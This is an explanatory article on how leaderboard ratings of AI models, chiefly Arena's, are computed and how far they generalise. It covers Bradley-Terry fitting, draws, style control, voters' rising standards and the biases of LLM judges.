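# How ratings of AI models depend on judges, prompts and opponents, and how far they generalise

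## What is an AI model's rating, and what goes into it?

An AI model's rating is a single number that places the model on a scale relative to other models or to tasks. Evaluators estimate it from two main kinds of results. In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same prompt (the text a user types in) and picks the better one. In a scored evaluation, each answer gets its own mark, which is either right or wrong or a number of points. Developers quote ratings when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between products.

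The best-known ratings of language models, the systems behind chatbots, come from Arena, a public voting site. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study critical of the site, describes it as the de facto standard for comparing generative models. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Two Google models led, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Interpreting that seven-point lead requires knowing how the site turns votes into ratings.

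### One battle on Arena

On Arena, a user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes before the site reveals which models they were. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the same pair keeps answering follow-up messages until the user votes, and the site then draws a new pair. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Votes from a separate mode, in which users choose the two models themselves, do not count towards the leaderboard.

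Arena selects the models for each battle. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every publicly available model typically has the same chance of selection, with some adjustments, and at least one model in each battle must be public. Developers may also enter unreleased models under code names, including several variants at a time. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. If those votes were cast before the model's release, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until it has collected enough new votes.

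Arena does not count every vote. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that thins out very common prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and another that drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4%. Since September 2025 Arena has also discarded votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into battles partway through. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a correction for each bias to its statistical fit.

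Voters can declare a tie or reject both answers as bad instead of picking a winner. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that draws made up roughly 30–40% of the battles in three public Arena datasets. They say Arena counts a draw as both a win and a loss, which pulls the two models' ratings together, but they doubt that a draw is evidence of equal ability. When they left draws out of the rating updates, their predictions of later battles (draws included) became 1–3% more accurate in relative terms. Draws were also about 1.4 times as likely on prompts that a language model had labelled very easy, while closeness of rating hardly predicted them.

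Arena publishes a version of the text table without ties. In autumn 2026, the top model led a Google model near tenth place by 36 points in that version and by 29 in Arena's default table. The order near the top was almost the same in both.

The value of a "both are bad" vote is less clear. Older site code, reproduced in ehalit's thread *Human level representation?*, treated it as a tie and gave each model half a point, so two models that both failed a user got the same credit as two that both did well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a coding of 128,287 Arena comparisons for research, gives half a point for a tie but zero for a "both are bad" vote. Arena's FAQ and policy page give no rule for it.

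The leaderboard shows a confidence interval, the number of votes and a rank spread beside each score. LMArena introduced the spread as the range from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above that model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of that model's interval. In the autumn 2026 table, one Google model had 1487 ± 3 points from 132,181 votes and a spread of 13 to 31. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot had 1485 ± 10 points from 3,995 votes and a spread of 9 to 50. The site had previously shown only the best possible rank, which LMArena acknowledged favoured new models with wide intervals. The intervals account for the noise from having a limited number of votes, but not for how different voters or prompts would have changed the scores.

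### From votes to a number

The statistical model behind Arena's ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. It gives each competitor a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

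Most leaderboards report the result on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. If Δ is A's lead over B in Elo points, the same formula reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance, and a lead of 30 points only about 54%. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by seven points, which gives it a 51% chance of winning, and leads the model in fifteenth place by 34 points, which gives it a 55% chance. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model 222 points below Gemini 4 Carbon, should win a little more than one in five battles against it. Where ties count as half a win, these percentages are expected scores (wins plus half the ties), not the share of outright wins. The formula doesn't treat a tie as a separate outcome, but *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024)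 extends it to give ties their own probability.

To fit the model, a computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. With these strengths, each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number of wins. The fit can also compare models that have never met. Suppose A beats B in 64% of battles and B beats C in 64%. Each gap is then 100 points, so A leads C by 200, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. This prediction assumes that the votes follow the formula. If A beats C only half the time, no three ratings can reproduce all the results, and the fitted ratings are a compromise that depends on how often each pair met.

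The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model on the leaderboard would leave every predicted probability unchanged, so the votes cannot determine where zero lies, and whoever runs the leaderboard has to choose. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, regard the usual multiplication by 400 and addition of 1,000 as purely cosmetic. The sample output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, rates OpenAI's o3 at 1079 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1061. On the site in autumn 2026, they were rated about 1432 and 1409. The levels differ by about 350 points, but in both cases o3 should win about 53% of the time. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, which covers models that turn text into speech, centres its scale on 1500, and a 1450 there cannot be compared with a 1450 on Arena.

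A rating of this kind therefore does not measure absolute quality. If every model on the site became twice as useful, but voters kept preferring the same ones in the same proportions, the ratings would not change.

People often use "Elo" for the scale and for a method of computing ratings, and the method is a different matter. In chess, Elo ratings change after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

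The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, the expected result comes from the formula above, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. If two models both start at 1000, K is 32 and each model wins one battle, the order of the battles decides which finishes ahead. If A wins the first, the ratings go to 1016 and 984. B then earns about 17.5 points for winning the second, because it was rated lower, and finishes roughly three points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead by the same margin. Fitting the ratings to both votes at once rates the models as equal, whichever vote came first.

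Counting recent games more heavily makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but a language model with fixed weights stays the same, so an old vote is as informative as a new one, at least while voters and their prompts stay similar. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Arena replaced online Elo updates with a Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023. In the Michigan researchers' tests, Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, gave the most consistent results. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to the battles that occur most often, accepting wider confidence intervals as a result.

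### A question in the opponent's place

Nothing in the formula requires the opponent to be another model. Item response theory (IRT), a family of methods from educational testing, estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, gives the chance that a test taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

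This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the second model. A model wins by answering correctly, and a hard question is one that most models get wrong. On the Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above a question has a 64% chance of answering it correctly. The zero point is again a convention, since adding the same amount to all abilities and difficulties leaves these probabilities unchanged. Scored evaluations can therefore also produce ratings and put models and tasks on one scale. Angelopoulos and colleagues did something similar when they rated models jointly with target phrases, treating the task itself as an opponent.

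When every model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their number of correct answers. It becomes useful when models have taken different tests, because it gives more credit for seven right answers out of ten on hard questions than for seven out of ten on easy ones. More elaborate versions give each question a second number for how sharply it separates strong from weak test takers, and these versions are no longer exactly analogous to Bradley–Terry.

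Scores can also be turned back into battles. Evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, the documentation of an evaluation tool, describes a method from TabArena, a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data. Models are compared in pairs, and the one with the better score on a dataset wins that battle. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, and every dataset has equal weight in the fit. The margin of victory doesn't count, so a model that wins narrowly on most datasets and fails badly on a few can rank first.

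### The protocol

A rating thus depends on several decisions as well as on the model. This reference uses "protocol" to mean everything that is fixed when a rating is produced, and divides it into five parts. The table compares Arena's text leaderboard with an ordinary scored test.

| Part of the protocol | Arena's text leaderboard | A mathematics test with an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator: whoever or whatever decides the outcome | The user who wrote the prompt | A program that checks the answer against the key |
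| Prompts | Whatever users type, after filtering | A fixed list of questions |
| Opponent pool: the models compared, and how often each pair meets | Public models with roughly equal chances of selection, plus unreleased ones | None, since the questions take its place |
| Scoring rule | Win 1, tie ½, loss 0 | Right 1, wrong 0 |
| Statistical fit | Bradley–Terry with reweighting and corrections | Percentage correct, or an IRT model |

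Other combinations are common. The judge may be a paid expert or another language model, called an LLM judge. Some evaluations save money by comparing all models with one fixed anchor model instead of with each other. The fit may also include extra terms. Arena uses them to adjust for the style of an answer as distinct from its content, which it calls style control.

A rating applies to a model in a particular configuration, so the same model can have more than one. Arena lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 twice, with 1,503 points at its "High" setting and 1,496 without it. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers could also choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message.

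Arena's changelog includes one protocol change that moved ratings and another that hardly did. In October 2026, the site revised its score for command-line mistakes on the leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. An LLM judge replaced a set of simple rules for deciding what counted as a mistake, and the score now measured how often a model made mistakes instead of how quickly it recovered from them. Arena reported that many models shifted, although the models themselves had not changed. In January 2026, by contrast, a large repair of the site's data processing, which applied the vote filters more consistently, changed the rankings only minimally. The effect of each part of the protocol has to be measured case by case.

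### Three readings of a rating

Arena's text leaderboard gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1,527 points. The most modest reading is that this number best fits the recorded votes, given Arena's voters, prompts, opponents and rules. Read this way, the rating could be wrong only if there were an error in the data or the computation. The leaderboard's 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, and the fit reduces all of their results to one number per model. Many of those pairs have never been compared, because Arena retires old models.

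Readers usually want more than a record of past votes, and may expect a model to do about as well under similar protocols, with other voters, new prompts or somewhat different opponents. Tang and colleagues tested how well ratings predict votes by replaying Arena battles in order and predicting each one from the ratings up to that moment. With Bradley–Terry updates, and with draws ruled out, the predictions were right for about 61% of text battles, 65% of battles between search systems and 70% of battles between models that handle images. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many models on the site have similar ratings, which helps explain the low figure for text, since even a perfectly accurate 30-point lead picks the winner only 54% of the time. The ratings therefore do help predict the next vote, but this is the easiest version of the test because that vote comes from the same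 site, under the same rules and from much the same crowd.

The most ambitious reading of a rating is that it measures a capability, something the model can do in settings that look nothing like the evaluation. Arena encourages this reading. Its text leaderboard includes the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and according to its help page (Arena, 2026), the rankings reflect how models perform in practical use. In an earlier post, LMArena wrote of "collective, real-world judgment". Such claims need what psychologists and educational testers call construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the property that its users say it measures. That property, the "construct", could be intelligence, reading ability or skill at everyday chat. Nobody can observe it directly, so testers have to infer it from behaviour.

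Successfully predicting votes does not establish a rating's construct validity. If voters everywhere preferred longer answers, whatever they contained, ratings from one crowd would predict the next crowd's votes very well, and a developer could raise its model's rating by making it wordier. The rating would be reproducible, but it would partly measure length. *The Leaderboard Illusion* raises a real concern of this kind, that developers fit their models to the particular dynamics of Arena rather than to general quality. Evidence for construct validity has to come from agreement with different measures of the same capability, from ratings that don't change when something irrelevant to the capability does, and from success at predicting how models perform in actual work.

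## Do human voters agree with one another, and do their standards stay fixed?

The Bradley–Terry formula has a strength for each model but no term for the voter. If it gives one model a 64% chance of beating another, the figure is the same for a programmer who wants terse code and a student who wants a patient explanation. The figure may be accurate as an average, so that about 64 of 100 random voters would prefer the first model, but it predicts individual voters' preferences poorly if they want different things.

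In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) regard Arena's reliance on an average voter as the main conceptual flaw in its method. In their example, 60% of voters rank six models, A to F, in alphabetical order, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In any pairing, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes.

If every pair meets equally often, the fitted ratings put A first and F last, about 118 Elo points apart. The formula then gives A a 66% chance of beating F. The true figure is 60% for the voters as a whole, and either 100% or 0% for any one voter, depending on their camp.

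Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a very different population that would produce the same ratings. It has ten equal groups, each with its own ordering of the models, and its votes split by the same percentages for every pair. Everyone in it would find their favourite among the top three models, whereas in the population with two camps, those three are the ones that 40% of users like least. An evaluator could tell the two populations apart only by following the same voters through several battles.

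The researchers instead use local stability, a rule from the theory of electing committees. A list of the top k models is stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the example with two camps, the list A, B, C fails because 40% of users prefer F to all three, and the limit is 33%. The list A, B passes because the limit for two models is 50%. The researchers build their ranking in rounds, looking each time for models that suit the users whom the earlier choices served badly.

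The method chooses each user's battles based on earlier votes, so it can't be applied to votes Arena has already collected. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore tested it on simulated users. They took 20 leading models and the 20 largest prompt categories in Arena's data, and gave the users in each category preferences close to that category's ranking of the models. When users within a category agreed closely, the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking failed the stability test for lists of four and five models. With moderate agreement it failed only for lists of five, and with wide disagreement it never failed, while the new method passed every time. The ordinary ranking failed in only a few cases, and the differences between simulated users came from prompt categories, so the test shows little about how divided Arena's real voters are.

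How much the objection matters also depends on what the ranking is for. A company that must choose one chatbot for all its customers may want the model that pleases the average voter. Someone choosing a model for personal use would do better with a ranking from voters who share their tastes.

### Crowds and experts

Measuring how often voters disagree is hard because two people would have to judge the same pair of answers, and on Arena each person normally judges replies to their own prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that prompts almost never recur across different pairs of models. When two voters reach opposite verdicts on the same two models, they may have different tastes, the weaker model may have written the better answer in one of the two cases, or one voter may have been careless.

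For a while, Arena's video leaderboards were an exception. People voted on a public server on Discord, a chat platform, where bystanders could vote on the same pair of clips as the person who had requested them. Arena also published a separate ranking based only on requesters' votes. In March 2026, after moving the voting to its own site, Arena limited voting on each pair to its requester and dropped the separate ranking.

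The most important disagreement may be between ordinary voters and experts, who can spot errors that others miss. Arena lets anyone vote because it holds that good evaluation reflects "not just expert opinion". In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers to which the researchers had deliberately added flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This is a reason for caution about untrained voters, but it doesn't show that hiring experts solves the problem. The added flaws may also be easier or harder to notice than the errors that models make by themselves.

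Arena's Expert leaderboard, which opened in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of prompts that need the most specialised reasoning. The people who wrote those prompts also cast the votes. They may well be experts, but no second group judges the same answers, so the leaderboard cannot show whether different groups of voters agree.

### How style control works

Voters respond to presentation as well as content. LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, measured this effect in *Does style matter?* (2024) and introduced style control to correct for it. The method starts by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, lists and bold passages in each answer.

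The next step turns each count into a relative difference between the two answers:

(count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

For two answers of 520 and 500 tokens the result is 0.02, and for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. After putting the four differences on a common scale, LMSYS adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

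Here each z is one of the style differences, and each γ is a weight for how strongly that difference sways votes. The fit estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together, but the leaderboard uses only the strengths, which estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. On the Elo scale, one unit of the length difference corresponded to about 43 points, and one unit of the list difference to about five. Style control applies the same weights to all voters, which adds the assumption that they share a taste in style to the existing assumption that they share a taste in models.

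The correction changed some models' ranks considerably. The table gives their ranks on the overall leaderboard in August 2024, where models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
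| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The leader kept first place, but two small models whose answers were attractively presented fell behind larger ones. The pattern was similar on difficult prompts, where GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. Such shifts look larger in ranks than in ratings when many models have nearly equal ratings.

### Style that goes with quality

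Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles, which would normally put it 70 points ahead. A's answers are usually longer, and when the two answers are the same length, each model wins half the battles. Style control therefore attributes A's whole lead to length and rates the models as equal. That is right if voters simply like long answers, but A's answers may be longer because they include the working that makes them correct, and A may win only half of the equal-length battles because it left the working out of those answers. The votes and lengths would be the same in both cases, so style control would rate the models as equal in the second case too, even though A is better.

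LMSYS acknowledges this limit and gives the same kind of example, a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. A feature's weight includes the effect of anything correlated with it that is left out of the fit. In LMSYS's own figures, lists had a weight of 0.111 when the fit included formatting but not length, and 0.031 once length was added, because longer answers also tend to contain more lists. Correctness is always left out, so the weights of features correlated with it include some of its effect. Separating the effects of style and correctness would require varying an answer's length or layout at random while keeping its content the same. LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

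Style control can also remove too little of style's effect, since it adjusts only for the features on its list. Arena later used a Google model to label the tone of answers, from very negative to very positive, and counted emojis. Very positive answers won 64% of battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena added tone and emojis to the style terms, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The same ambiguity applies here, because a friendly answer may also be more helpful.

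The right correction for style may also differ between uses. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on search systems differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. Arena's archive of past leaderboards, made public in 2026, has versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. If a model ranks very differently in the two versions, its position depends heavily on how the reader interprets style. Length and formatting are unlikely to explain the position of a model whose ranks agree.

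Voters' taste for style seems to change slowly. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found fairly stable style weights in votes from April to July 2025. That period is short, and voters' idea of an acceptable answer could have changed even while the style weights stayed stable.

### Rising standards

When people complain that a chatbot has become worse, the developer may have changed the model or the users may have become harder to please, and it is difficult to tell which from ordinary use. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separated the two explanations using Arena's public voting log from May 2023 to August 2024. It kept only battles between "frozen" models, meaning dated versions that developers promise not to change, such as gpt-4-0314, and models with fixed, published weights. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models.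 The analysis compared each pair only with its own results at other times, so the arrival of better or worse pairs could not create a trend.

Voters became steadily harsher. The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters compared most pairs for a much shorter time, and 92% of the votes came in 2024, so the long-term trend is pieced together from many short, overlapping series. Among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

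Harder prompts could have produced the same pattern. Controlling for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty reduced the rise only to 1.63 points a month, and it was still 1.30 points on easy English prompts with a single reply. However, the log has no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues could not compare verdicts on identical prompts. Companies may also have changed how they ran the supposedly fixed models. Among models whose answers kept a stable length, which makes such changes less likely, the rise was 1.16 points. While Arena's voting page stayed the same, the rise was at least 1.03 points. Across 28 versions of the analysis, the estimates ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month.

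The rise in votes rejecting both answers also appeared within individual voters, so a change in the crowd, such as from enthusiasts in 2023 to sceptics in 2024, probably doesn't fully explain it. Among 24,508 voters active over at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later, it was 2.30 points a month. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. A person's first vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later it was cast. The log records voters by network address, so some "voters" may be households or offices.

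The researchers explain this with adaptation-level theory from psychology, which holds that people judge things against a standard formed by their past experience. On this account, the same answer looked worse to voters as AI in general improved. A single encounter with a strong model did not make voters harsher in the next battle. The evidence for the explanation is indirect, because the models on the site improved at an almost constant rate over these months and their influence cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew at the same pace.

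### Why the comparisons held steady

When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% confidence interval for the total change over the 7.4 months of data was −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen by up to 9.4 points in the first months of the study, when few people voted and the site had a small set of early models, and it levelled off only from December 2023. This share also pools many pairs of models, so opposite changes in different pairs could have cancelled out.

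Chen and colleagues explain the contrast with a simple model of a vote. Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 5, and accepts anything worth at least 5. The voter picks the first answer. A year later the same voter expects at least 7 and rejects both, but still thinks the first is better. The voter can choose between two answers by comparing them on the screen, but rejecting both requires a remembered standard, which experience can shift without changing the order of the answers. Voters may also have marked both answers down because they began to notice more flaws, which the votes do not distinguish from higher expectations.

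Comparisons between models can change when voters raise their standards. If the stronger model would have won well over two-thirds of the votes that turned into rejections, its share of the remaining decisive votes would have fallen. In 2024 its share did not fall, but this is an empirical finding and does not follow from the statistical model.

Rising standards can still affect ratings through the scoring rule. Suppose a site counts "both are bad" as a tie, as Arena's older code did, and the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 65% of all votes are decisive, the stronger model scores 61% and leads by 76 Elo points. If more rejections reduce the decisive share to 50%, it scores 58% and leads by 58 points. The gap shrinks by 18 points even though no voter has changed their mind about which model is better. The battles that Arena inserts into one-model chats avoid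 this problem because the site counts them only when the user picks a winner.

### Correcting absolute verdicts

Voters' standards on Arena rose along with the quality of the models. Across all battles, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although by their ratings, an average model from the later month would be expected to score 78% against one from the earlier month. That share is therefore not a reliable measure of absolute quality, which ratings from pairwise comparisons also leave out.

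Researchers can use frozen models to correct for this drift, because it was similar for nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues studied the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Rejections of a model's own pairs rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers estimated how harsh voters were each month from the pairs that did not include it, then subtracted this from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. For example, if rejections have risen by six points since the start for the other pairs and by seven for the model's own, only one point counts against the model. After the correction, the average trend fell to 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

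This re-anchoring serves a different purpose from the fixed reference that LMArena used in its analysis of ratings over time. LMArena held one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points and placed every other model relative to it. That makes rating levels comparable between dates, but it doesn't show whether voters still find Mixtral's answers acceptable. To measure that, a site has to keep old models in its battles and record how often voters reject them. The old models would still be answering new prompts, so a stricter reference would be a set of saved prompts and answers that new voters judge again at intervals. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking voters in every battle which answer is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable.

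The corrected figure is better for judging whether a model has deteriorated, but it doesn't measure whether people are satisfied. A user who now needs more from a chatbot has a real complaint even if the chatbot has not changed.

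## What changes when a language model is the judge?

Human votes are slow and costly to collect, and on Arena the voters' standards rose while they were voting. Many evaluators therefore have an LLM judge pick the better answer, and fit ratings to its verdicts as if they were human votes. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that cost as little as 25 cents per thousand verdicts. The standards of a judge with published weights don't rise over time, and evaluators can have it judge the same two answers again years later. A judge that a company runs on its own servers is less dependable, because the company can change or retire it.

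When a language model is the judge, the rating depends on that judge's habits instead of the mixed tastes of thousands of voters. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5's win rate against a fixed baseline on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another. Those win rates correspond to an Elo lead of 230 points over the baseline and a deficit of six. Changing the judge moved Gemini 2.5 from second place to eighth. The published margins of error were only about two percentage points because they covered the limited number of prompts and not the choice of judge.

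### From two answers to a verdict

An LLM judge follows a written instruction. The Arena-Hard instruction, reproduced in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. The model must then choose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". In Arena-Hard's original procedure, the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two candidate answers with it.

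Judges can also be instructed to give scores. Kargi and Salinas had their judges mark each answer from 1 to 10 on adherence to the instructions, helpfulness, factuality, completeness, clarity and fluency. They averaged the six marks and subtracted B's average from A's. To offset any preference for the answer shown first, they repeated the judging with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the two differences. If the two orders favoured different answers, the battle counted as a tie. Otherwise, a positive average counted as a win for A and a negative one as a loss. For example, if A leads by 0.5 points when shown first but trails by 0.2 when shown second, the battle is a tie, even though A leads by 0.15 on average.

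This conversion treats a narrow win and a crushing one alike. JudgeArena, an open-source tool for running such evaluations, instead turns two scores from 0 to 10 into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score for A − score for B)))

A has a 57% chance of winning if it scores 10 and its opponent scores 9, and a 94% chance if the opponent scores 1. The Bradley–Terry fit can use these probabilities in place of wins and losses.

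Evaluators can also average out the effect of answer order when the judge is a language model. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average the probability that the judge picks A when A comes first and the probability that it picks A when B comes first. If these are 70% and 40%, the result is 55%. This method favours neither position, but it can hide how much the judge's preference changed with the order.

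A judge's verdict can also conflict with its own scores. In 11.6% of the decisive battles that Kargi and Salinas examined, the verdict favoured the answer the judge had scored lower.

### Position, length and family

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured it with twelve judges and 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. When judges saw a pair in both orders, they chose the first answer both times in 15.0% of decisions on average, and the second both times in 4.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 kept its verdict after a swap in 87% of cases, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B did so in 31%. Judging both orders removes most of the effect on ratings. When Kargi and Salinas used a single order, the average error changed by about three Elo points, but the ratings of some leading models moved by more than 100.

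Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. People often prefer longer answers too. In the PRIMEAPE data, model judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and human annotators in 60.2%. For overall quality, judges and people favoured longer answers about equally when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but judges chose the longer answer nine percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long. The longer answers also differed in content, so length alone may not explain the gap.

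A judge may also favour answers from itself or from related models, a bias called self-preference. Counting such verdicts would not reveal it, because the related model may really be better. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore compared each judge with human annotators and with unrelated judges on the same answers. Nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed an excess preference of 5 to 11 percentage points, the largest being GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. However, GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. Self-preference may have contributed to Gemini 2.5's 79% on Arena-Hard, since the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5 as its judge.

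Pooling several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE agreed with one another more than with people, and in 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict, which differed from the human one. A majority vote among them did no better than the best single judge. Qian and colleagues add a noise term for each judge to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that reliable judges get more weight, and estimate it without human votes. This can identify an erratic judge, but a bias that all the judges share would look like agreement.

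### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, compares each model's answers with those of one fixed GPT-4 model and reports how often an LLM judge prefers them. Since a model could raise this win rate by writing more, the benchmark also has a length-controlled version. It fits a formula to the verdicts that, in simplified form, reads:

P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q + w × d)))

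Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, w is how much length affects the judge's verdicts, and q is the model's advantage when the lengths are equal. After estimating q and w, the method sets d to zero and recalculates the win rate. If q is 0.1 and the extra length adds 0.3, setting d to zero lowers the model's chance of winning from 60% to 52%.

This applies the idea behind Arena's style control to an LLM judge's verdicts and to comparisons with a single baseline. It has the same weakness when longer answers are also better.

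The correction can also remove too much if the aim is to predict human votes. In the PRIMEAPE figures, people shared most of the judges' preference for longer answers, and only the difference of 4.7 percentage points was specific to the judges. Setting the length term to zero removes both the shared preference and the judges' extra preference. A length-controlled win rate therefore estimates how a model would do if length didn't matter, rather than how often people would prefer its answers.

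### How far judge-based ratings depart from human ones

LLM judges often disagree with voters on single battles. Kargi and Salinas had each of eight open-weight judges re-judge about 25,000 Arena battles among 55 models. Each judge matched the voter's verdict, counting ties, in 44–49% of battles. Ties caused much of the disagreement. Voters declared them in about 40% of battles, while the judges' rates ranged from 13% to 47%. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, they agreed 72–78% of the time.

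Another person might not agree with Arena's voters much more than a language model does. Lushtaku and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Their best model judges scored 0.17 against the voters, and the researchers scored about 0.2 when they re-judged 200 battles themselves. The samples were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the votes rather than from defects in the judges.

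A rating averages over many battles, so mistakes that favour no particular model tend to cancel out. In Kargi and Salinas's data, each judge's ranking of the 55 models correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. Closely matched models are harder to rank. For the 20 models with the most battles in a newer Arena dataset, Lushtaku and colleagues found correlations of only 0.67 to 0.78 when general-purpose models judged using JudgeArena's own instruction, and the confidence intervals were very wide.

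The same researchers also had LLM judges decide 2,000 Arena battles among 20 models, fitted Elo ratings to the verdicts, and compared these with the ratings from human votes. With JudgeArena's default judge, the average error was 54 points per model. A model rated 54 points too high would appear to have a 58% chance of beating an equally strong opponent whose rating was correct. If the opponent were rated 54 points too low, the apparent chance would be 65%. If both were rated 54 points too high, the errors would cancel out. Only 34 points separate first place from fifteenth on Arena's text leaderboard, so an evaluation with errors of this size could not reliably rank the leading models.

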